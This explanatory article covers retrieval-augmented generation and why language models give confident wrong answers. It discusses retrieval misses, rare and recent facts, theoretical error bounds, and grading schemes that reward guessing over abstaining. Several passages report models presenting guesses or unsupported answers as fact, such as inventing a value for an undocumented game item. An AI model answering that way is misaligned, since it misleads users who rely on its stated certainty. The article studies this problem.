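# Retrieval and grounding in language models: how missing data leads to confident wrong answers

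## The parts of a grounded system and the places where data can be missing

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a set of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer given those passages. The aim is grounding, which means basing the answer on identified source text and not only on what the model learned in training. Companies typically use RAG with their own documents, such as contracts, medical records and staff handbooks.

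Retrieval greatly reduces wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports that a model with no documents got about 56% of 1,000 short factual questions wrong, while three commercial RAG products got 2–3% wrong. The remaining errors are harder to remove, and many start with a missing fact. The model may never have learned it, the documents may not contain it, or the search may have failed to return the passage that contains it.

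### What a language model retains

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted its training text well. Any facts the weights retain can be seen only in what the model writes, because the weights contain no list of facts that a program could look up. Facts that a model can state without being given any documents are usually called parametric memory.

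In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named RAG, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave BART, a model with 400 million weights, the opening words "The Sun" and no documents. BART completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*, so the title had to come from its weights.

Parametric memory stops growing when training ends. It cannot contain a policy that a company wrote last month or never published. But the model computes probabilities for the next token whether or not it has learned the relevant fact, so it can always generate an answer.

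### One question, from documents to answer

In an invented example, a company runs an assistant for its staff, and someone asks how many days of parental leave contractors in Portugal receive. The assistant can search the company's knowledge base, which contains policies for employees in Portugal (140 days) and contractors in Spain (30 days). Nobody uploaded a policy for contractors in Portugal, so the assistant should reply that the documents don't cover this case.

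Most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question, starting with software that cuts each document into passages, also called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's current document search, gives a default of 800 tokens per passage, with each passage repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before. The overlap makes a cut less likely to separate sentences that belong together. A cut can still separate the heading "Contractors, Spain" from the line "30 days", leaving no single passage with the complete fact even though it is in the knowledge base.

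A separate embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. (An older OpenAI service, described in OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, used 256 numbers per passage.) Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the score of a passage *z* for a question *x* is the dot product of their vectors: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. The probability that the system gives to the passage grows with the exponential of that score,

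p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)),

where d(z) is the vector of the passage and q(x) the vector of the question. Many current systems use cosine similarity, which is the same sum after scaling both vectors to length one.

Comparing vectors finds matches that comparing words would miss. OpenAI's guide compares the question "When did we go to the moon?" with a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969. The guide counts no words in common, so their keyword similarity is 0%, but their cosine similarity is 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake has a keyword similarity of 40% to the question but a cosine similarity of only 28%. Products often run both kinds of search and merge the rankings.

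The software keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 in training, while OpenAI returns up to 10 by default and up to 50 on request. Ten passages of up to 800 tokens each come to at most 8,000 tokens, or perhaps a dozen pages. The model receives only those passages from a knowledge base that may contain millions of pages.

Some passage always has the highest score, even when none answers the question. For the parental-leave question, the policy for employees in Portugal and the policy for contractors in Spain would probably score highest, since each matches most of the question. A developer can set a minimum score, but the default in the older OpenAI service was zero. Similarity of topic is also a poor guide to whether a passage contains the answer.

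The search can also miss a passage that exists. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, built a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, with 700 questions that the documents could answer. Their search returned five passages per question, which included the passage the question came from 91.0% of the time. For the other 9%, or about 63 questions, that passage was in the knowledge base but never reached the model.

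Finally, the software puts the passages and the question into the model's context, usually with an instruction to rely on the passages, and the model writes its answer token by token as before. (Lewis and colleagues ran their model once per passage and combined the predictions, weighting each by its retrieval score. Current products generally put all the passages into one prompt.) The passages change the probabilities of the next token, but the model still uses its weights to compute those probabilities. In the parental-leave case, the context contains two numbers of days, 140 and 30, both close to the words "parental leave". An answer using either number would be fluent but unsupported.

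### What the developer controls

The closed knowledge base described above gives the developer the most control over sources. The developer chooses every document, the size of the passages and the number of results, and can filter the search, for instance to files marked with a certain region or date. But the model can still draw on its parametric memory. OpenAI accurately describes uploaded files as a way to "augment the models' inherent knowledge", since the documents add to that memory without switching it off. In OpenAI's tool the model also decides whether to search. If it doesn't, the answer comes from the weights and whatever was already in the conversation.

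With web search, the developer no longer chooses the documents but can still set some limits on them. Anthropic, for example, lets a developer cap the number of searches and either allow or block particular websites. Web search suits questions about recent public events. It would do little for the parental-leave question and might do harm, because the web has many pages about parental leave in Portugal but none that states this company's policy for contractors.

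If there are only a few documents, the developer can skip the search and put them in the prompt whole. Then no search can miss the right passage, and the developer knows exactly what text the model received. But *SoK*, a survey of RAG systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), notes that models frequently ignore relevant material in the middle of a long input. Including whole documents also doesn't help when the information isn't in them, such as when a handbook has no policy for contractors in Portugal.

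The survey mainly covers agentic RAG, in which the model runs the search itself. A basic RAG system searches once and then writes, while an agent chooses at each step whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop, and can base each new query on earlier results. The developer sets the tools and the maximum number of steps, but not the queries. Thakur and colleagues tested a limited version, in which the model could request up to two more rounds of retrieval if it judged the first passages insufficient. An agent might follow the parental-leave question with searches for "freelancer leave" or "Lisbon office benefits". These would help if the policy existed under another name, but it doesn't exist, so the agent has to determine at some point that more searching won't find it.

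### Four cases

In any configuration, a question falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the weights hold the fact and whether the context does. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, used this division to train models to say "I don't know", and Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, adopted it with nearly the same definitions. Both groups test the weights by asking the model the question several times with no documents and checking whether the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold. They test the context by having another model, GPT-4o, judge whether the retrieved passages state or imply the correct answer. The first test is imprecise because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a model's success can vary with the wording of the prompt.

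The parental-leave question fits all four cases if its circumstances change a little:

| Weights hold the fact? | Context holds it? | The parental-leave version | Right behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The company published the policy years ago, and the search returns it | Answer from the passage |
| Yes | No | The company published the policy years ago, but the search returns only the near misses | Answer from memory in an open assistant; decline in a closed one |
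| No | Yes | The policy is internal, and the search returns it | Answer from the passage |
| No | No | The policy is in neither the training data nor the knowledge base | Decline |

The second row is the contentious one. Sun and colleagues and Shin and colleagues train the model to answer from memory in this case, and they count "I don't know" as a mistake because the model could have been right. That seems correct for a general assistant. But a company that promises answers from its own documents has made a narrower promise, and Do Rosario and colleagues score an answer from memory as a violation. The parental-leave assistant belongs with the closed systems, because even if its weights held an old copy of the policy, nobody could tell from the answer whether that policy was still in force.

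In the fourth row, both training methods teach the model to decline. The training data marks every other reply as worse, including the correct answer. A model that states a fact correctly without a source has made a lucky guess, and rewarding that would teach it to keep guessing.

Often neither the retrieved passages nor the model's weights contain the answer, at least in research data. Sun and colleagues tested for this in three public datasets, using three Wikipedia passages per question and Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Both sources lacked the answer for 1,159 of 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions (32%), 2,976 of 11,313 in TriviaQA (26%) and 854 of 2,032 in WebQuestions (42%). A larger model with a better search would leave fewer questions about public facts without an answer in either source. For questions about private documents, the weights contain almost nothing relevant,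 so the answer depends almost entirely on the search and on which documents people have uploaded.

A model that declines to answer should also make clear that the answer is missing from the documents. Thakur and colleagues asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides in Minecraft, an item that the wiki first documented after the cut-off date of their document set. The search returned passages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, near misses like the policies for Portugal and Spain. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and so gave 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, said 8. The correct figure is 4. Qwen treated a gap in the documents as a fact about the game, though its reply resembles caution. The parental-leave assistant would make the same error if it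 replied that contractors in Portugal receive no leave.

### True answers that the documents do not support

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that the model presents as fact. A grounding violation is an answer that the knowledge base does not support, whether or not it is true. Writers often use "hallucination" for both, which hides the cases where an answer is only one of the two, such as a true answer that the knowledge base does not support.

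In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context states that Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true but contradicts the text the model was supposed to follow. If the model had answered 2001, it would have been faithful to the text but wrong about the world, and only correcting the document could fix that error. An answer can also be unfaithful without contradicting the text. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) considers a correct answer with an extra detail that is true but absent from the reference text. Checking the answer against the reference flags this detail, even though it would pass a check against the facts.

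In the parental-leave case, suppose the assistant takes the 30 days from the Spanish policy and gives that figure for Portugal, and the company does give its contractors in Portugal 30 days. The answer is true, but the passage behind it is about Spain, and the assistant would have given the same answer if the real figure were 10 days.

Do Rosario and colleagues measured how often this happens in products on sale. They gave each of the three RAG products the same 1,000 documents, one per question, and found that 18 of the documents did not contain the fact their question asked for. They kept those 18 questions as a test and put each to every product three times, so each product had 54 chances to decline:

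| Product | Answered, out of 54 | Of those, factually correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 |
| Gemini | 53 | 33 |

Of the 74 answers that the documents could not support, 45 were true, and an ordinary accuracy test would have counted them as correct. The authors work for CustomGPT.ai. Eighteen questions are too few to show whether its product differs from OpenAI's, but the gap between Gemini and both of them is far too large to be chance.

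Researchers have given credit for such answers since the start of RAG. Lewis and colleagues reported that when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, their system was still right 11.8% of the time. They presented this as an advantage over older systems that could only copy an answer out of a document. Some of those answers may have drawn on clues in the passages. All of the questions were about public facts, where parametric memory has a fair chance of being right. Do Rosario and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that the same readiness to answer would produce confident fabrication on private documents, because the weights would not contain the correct answer.

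## Which facts a model fails to learn or recall

A fact can be missing from a model's answer because the training text never contained it, as with a company's internal leave policy, or contained it too rarely for the model to learn it. The weights may also hold the fact, but the model can't recall it for a particular question. The user sees a wrong answer in each case. Much of the early research measured only answers, so it could show which facts models got wrong, but not whether the models had failed to learn or recall them.

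### Document counts and accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many relevant documents are in its training data. The training collections ran to hundreds of gigabytes, so they counted relevant documents using entity linking, software that finds the people, places and things in a text and matches each to a database entry. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence as relevant.

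A document can count as relevant without saying where Dante was born. The researchers checked 300 of the documents their software had picked for TriviaQA questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The counts are therefore rough, but accuracy rises steeply with them. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

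Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder, since human annotators who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test the effect of document count more directly, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web text. They then sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. There was little difference on the rare ones, because the first model had already done badly on them. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which may explain a small part of the drop.

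Counts should matter because each time a fact appears in the training text, training adjusts the weights slightly in its favour. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that the expected adjustment is proportional to how often the fact appears, and that later adjustments from more common text can overwrite it.

Kandpal and colleagues were pessimistic about fixing this with more training. Different text collections tend to cover the same facts. Across the five they compared, the rank correlations between document counts were 0.87 to 0.97. Accuracy improved with model size, but slowly. Extending the trend for BLOOM, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 weights, several million times BLOOM's size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Giving the model a passage containing the answer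 worked far better, especially for rare facts.

Researchers can't repeat this count for most current models. As *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes, developers generally don't disclose their training text, so counts from a public collection are only a proxy for counts in the text a given model was trained on.

### The bound for facts seen once

Low accuracy on rare facts doesn't by itself explain why a model writes a specific wrong date. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a statistical explanation for pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text and haven't yet been trained to follow instructions or decline questions. They argue that writing valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors, so a model will write errors where its training data gives no way to tell the two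 apart.

The set of plausible texts is finite and consists of *V*, the valid texts, and *E*, the errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. The training text follows a probability distribution *p* that gives no probability to errors. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in *E*.

Now use the same model as a classifier. Half of the test texts come from *p*, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from *E*. The model's verdict on a text *x* is "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, where "iiv" is short for "is it valid". The theorem is

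err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the 1/|E| threshold and the total probability that *p* gives to the same texts.

The proof handles the texts above and below the threshold separately:

- **Above the threshold**, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. So these texts add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
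- **Below the threshold**, the mistakes are valid texts that it labels errors. Call their total probability in the training distribution *b*. They make up b/2 of the test, so they add *b* to 2 · err_iiv. The model writes texts from below the threshold with probability at least b − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that can be valid, since there are at most |V| valid texts there and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors.

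Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

For birthdays, Kalai and colleagues use a version of the theorem that covers questions and their possible answers. Each birthday question has 1 correct date and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years), so the threshold is 1/364. Suppose the training text never mentioned a certain person's birthday, which makes all 365 dates equally likely as far as the model can tell. The model gives some number *k* of those dates a probability above the threshold. The correct date falls below it with probability (365 − k)/365, and on average a share k/365 of the wrong dates falls above it. The correct date makes up half of the test and the wrong dates the other half, so the expected share of wrong verdicts is

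½ · (365 − k)/365 + ½ · k/365 = ½

for any *k*. On unseen birthdays, the classifier does no better than a coin flip. If a share *m* of the questions concerns unseen birthdays, they add m/2 to err_iiv and therefore *m* to the bound.

Kalai and colleagues estimate *m* using a method that builds on Alan Turing's work. Their estimate is roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This works because, when one example is removed at random, its fact is new to the remaining data only if it appeared once. So if 20% of the birthday examples give a birthday that appears only once, about 20% of new birthday questions will concern birthdays the model never saw, and its error rate will be at least about 20%.

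The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. The errors fall mainly on birthdays missing from the data, and the model may have learned those that appear there only once.

The full theorem subtracts two more terms from the lower bound. The first is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, because "I don't know" counts as a second valid reply. The second is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where *N* is the number of training examples. The resulting bound holds with at least 99% probability. Before subtracting δ, it would be about 18% with 100 million birthday examples and only about 8% with 1 million, so it is close to 20% only with a very large dataset.

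The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that the facts follow no pattern, and that the questions come from the same distribution as in training. Errors in the training text would probably lead to more errors from the model. The most important assumption is that δ is small. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the total probability above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling it up or down would improve the model's predictions. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, which increases δ and removes the lower bound on errors, though common benchmarks reward guessing. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a finished product must make up birthdays.

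The bound also doesn't cover every kind of error. Almost every country's capital appears many times in training text, so the bound sets no minimum error rate for capitals, and models rarely get them wrong. References to real books and articles also tend to appear in several places, but models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

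Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 samples of movie facts. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. With perfect calibration, the lower bound on the hallucination rate would have risen with a slope of about 1, but miscalibration also increased, which lowers the bound.

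They also made calibration worse on purpose by repeating training examples. In T5-Small, a small language model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40%. The same late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination in those models, but only by 8–10%. So calibration does affect how much a model makes up, but changing it this way isn't a reliable fix.

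### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures of learning from failures of recall. They built WikiProfile, a benchmark with ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and ran it on 13 models from Google and OpenAI. One of the facts is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

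To test whether a model had encoded a fact in its weights, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer should come. The model either continued the text or answered a question at the end of it. The model attempted each question eight times, and a fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers were correct on either task. To test recall, the researchers left out the Wikipedia text and asked four questions, all of which the model had to pass. Two followed the order of the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?). They asked the recall questions both with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model generates before its answer.

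Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without thinking they failed to recall 25–33%. Even with thinking, 11–12% stayed out of reach. The researchers also compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. For Gemini 3 Pro the results were:

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
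| Recalled without thinking, of those encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with thinking, of those encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Out of 100 facts from the least viewed pages, the model can recall about 60 without thinking. It holds another 35 or so that it fails to recall, and only 5 or 6 seem to be missing from its weights.

The definitions explain some of this gap. Passing one of two tests with the article as a cue is much easier than passing four of four without it. The article text, about 116 words on average, may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The results with thinking are more convincing. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they hadn't encoded. Thinking doesn't give a model new information about the world, so if it reliably gets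 the right answer after thinking, its weights must have held the fact, or enough to work it out.

In earlier work on rare facts, Kandpal and colleagues showed that removing training documents lowers accuracy, but accuracy alone can't show whether a fact was missing from the model or just hard to recall. Many rare facts probably were missing from the models of 2022, and many are still missing from small models. Calderon and colleagues found that the version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. As the models grew, more of their remaining errors were failures of recall. For the largest current models, rarity seems to matter mostly because it makes a public fact harder to recall.

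Reverse questions also suggest that models can fail to recall facts they have encoded. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly but 74% when asked in reverse. When Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for most models. The models had encoded the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk, but they had more trouble generating the name when asked in the less familiar direction.

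Thinking helps here, which is a bit surprising because there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. When the researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. Repeating the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered, but past about 2,000 tokens, more repetition made the results worse.

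The second reason is that related facts help the model recall the one it needs. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking turned off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking. However, some of the facts the model generates are false, and when its thinking contained a false fact, the final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong.

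Models could probably recall facts better still. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can. Asking them to think step by step helped, and so did reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

### Private facts and the knowledge cutoff

Better recall would not help with the leave policy for contractors in Portugal, because a policy that never left the company's servers appears in no training documents. The facts in WikiProfile, including those from its least viewed pages, are public and come from a source that developers are likely to include in training. The 95–98% is a share of those facts, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond Wikipedia. A model that thinks about the leave policy could only guess what this company decided,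 based on other companies' policies or Portuguese law.

Many facts are public but less widely covered than those in Wikipedia. Badhe and colleagues list small languages, local cultures, specialist fields, and events that are either very recent or little discussed today. In law, for instance, models that do well on bar exam questions often make things up about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. Few documents discuss these statutes and rules, so both the document counts and the bound suggest that a model will be unreliable on them. No study discussed here has applied a test like WikiProfile to them, so it isn't clear how many of the errors come from missing knowledge and how many from poor recall.

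Recent facts are missing simply because a model's training text contains nothing new after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Developers usually publish a cutoff date, but they don't all define it the same way. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a cutoff of February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for training data.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures where models' financial knowledge actually ends. The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about facts that became public that month, such as an interest rate decision. Models answered without documents or search. For each model, the researchers fitted a line to accuracy over time that starts high, declines, and then stays low. They call the first month at the low level the boundary.

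| Model | Released | Cutoff given by developer | Measured boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | None | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

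The dates mostly agree to within a few months, but the boundary marks the end of a decline that may have started much earlier. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline began in October 2025, eight months before the stated cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so facts from the last months before a cutoff appear in fewer documents. Even before the boundary, a model may know little. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 37.0% of the January 2025 questions right and 27.2% of the February ones, when guessing would get 25%. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about one in six of the January answers.

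A model can also be right about events after its boundary. Li and colleagues asked for companies' quarterly earnings per share, giving only the company and the quarter and requiring a number. GPT-5.6 Sol came close enough in 87% of cases from before its decline began and in 31% of cases from after its boundary. Some of that 31% may be leftover knowledge, but earnings often resemble those of earlier quarters, so a plausible guess will sometimes be close. The other 69% were wrong, and a reader could not distinguish them from the correct answers by the numbers alone.

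In other cases, a model's knowledge ends long before its stated cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on US economic figures, stock prices and Federal Reserve decisions. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance after the middle of 2021, ten quarters earlier. These are narrow, numerical facts, and the model may well answer correctly about more prominent events from 2022 and 2023. A single date can't describe these differences, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used text from different periods.

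Asking a model whether it knows a fact doesn't settle the question either. Llama 3.3 claimed to know the figures for dates up to early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. GPT-5 had the opposite problem. Qian and colleagues found that it could pick the correct value for 76% of the facts but claimed to know only 38%, and it was right on 61% of those it said it did not know.

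## Why a model answers when it does not know

A missing fact explains why a model's answer is wrong, but not why the model answers at all. The model could write "I don't know", and current models sometimes do. One explanation for why they don't do so more often is how developers score them. Another comes from researchers who traced what happens inside a model just before it answers or declines.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

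Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing September 10 still gives it a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining gives it none. Kalai and colleagues show that this holds generally. If there are finitely many possible answers and one of them is correct, at least one must have a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score and abstaining scores 0, so abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading.

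Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. SWE-bench, for example, asks models to fix real software problems, and a model that says it couldn't find a fix gets the same zero as one that submits a wrong fix. The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, the instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. This grading can affect how models behave because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms, and a change that makes a model more cautious can look as if it made the model worse.

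OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's own small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based only on accuracy would rank o4-mini two points ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. When o4-mini gave an answer, it was right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

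### The threshold for answering

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Answering pays when this is greater than 0, which means p(1 + L) > L, or

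p > L/(1 + L).

In the parental-leave example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the 30 days in the Spanish policy also apply to contractors in Portugal. Whether the assistant should give that figure depends on the penalty:

| Penalty *L* | Answer if *p* is above | Expected score of answering at *p* = 60% | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | Answer |
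| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Decline |
| 4 | 80% | −1.0 | Decline |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Decline |

Rearranging the formula shows that the penalty needed for a threshold *t* is L = t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, states this formula correctly but lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. The correct penalty is 3, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%.

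A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking of OpenAI's two models. With a penalty of *L* per wrong answer, the average score per question is 0.24 − 0.75*L* for o4-mini and 0.22 − 0.26*L* for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once *L* exceeds about 0.04. At *L* = 1, the scores are −0.51 and −0.04, both below the zero a model would get by declining every question.

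The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. A single fixed penalty can't suit both cases, and a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, test questions that include their own scoring rule. A question might end with a note that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or equivalently that an abstention earns 75% of the credit. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0, then answering has the higher expected score when the probability *p* of being correct is above *t*, just as with the matching penalty. Testers can repeat the same questions with different penalties and check whether the model abstains more as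 the penalty rises.

To see what such rules would encourage, the researchers tested a simple way to reduce errors on four frontier models. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. With no scoring rule in the question, the results were:

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
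| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy by ten points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

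The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The check also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. With no penalty, the researchers told the models to always give their best guess, and therefore replaced the check with a step that picked the better of the two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points.

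The check again improved all four scores when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 to answers from models that had seen no scoring rule. Telling a model the scoring rule also lets it take the penalty into account when deciding whether to answer. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the penalty of 1 was hidden and 0.22 when it was stated. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 37% right to 46% when told there was no penalty, because it had been declining some questions that it could guess correctly.

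The same effect appears in a rerun of OpenAI's comparison. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When instructed in the question to guess, GPT-5-mini did better than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%. Its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, but only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it couldn't answer.

The models still answered too often when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Even when given the threshold, a model will answer too often if it overestimates its chance of being right.

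### Features that mark a name as known

The scoring argument treats a model as choosing the answer with the best expected score, but it doesn't describe what the model computes. Part of that computation seems to be a check on whether the model recognises the person or thing in the question.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this check in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. At each layer of a model, the text so far corresponds to a long vector. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite such a vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

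x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each direction *d* is called a feature, and its coefficient *a* measures how active the feature is. Many features are active only on a recognisable kind of text, such as text about one topic.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, such as a film's director and release year, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then calculated the difference between how often each feature was active on known names and on unknown ones. Some features separated the two groups well for all four entity types. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

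The researchers then tested whether these features affect the model's behaviour. Adding a multiple of a feature's direction to *x* makes the model compute as if that feature were more active. On 100 questions about unknown entities, boosting the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer almost every time, while removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The features were found in the version of Gemma with pretraining only, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training apparently put an existing signal to a new use.

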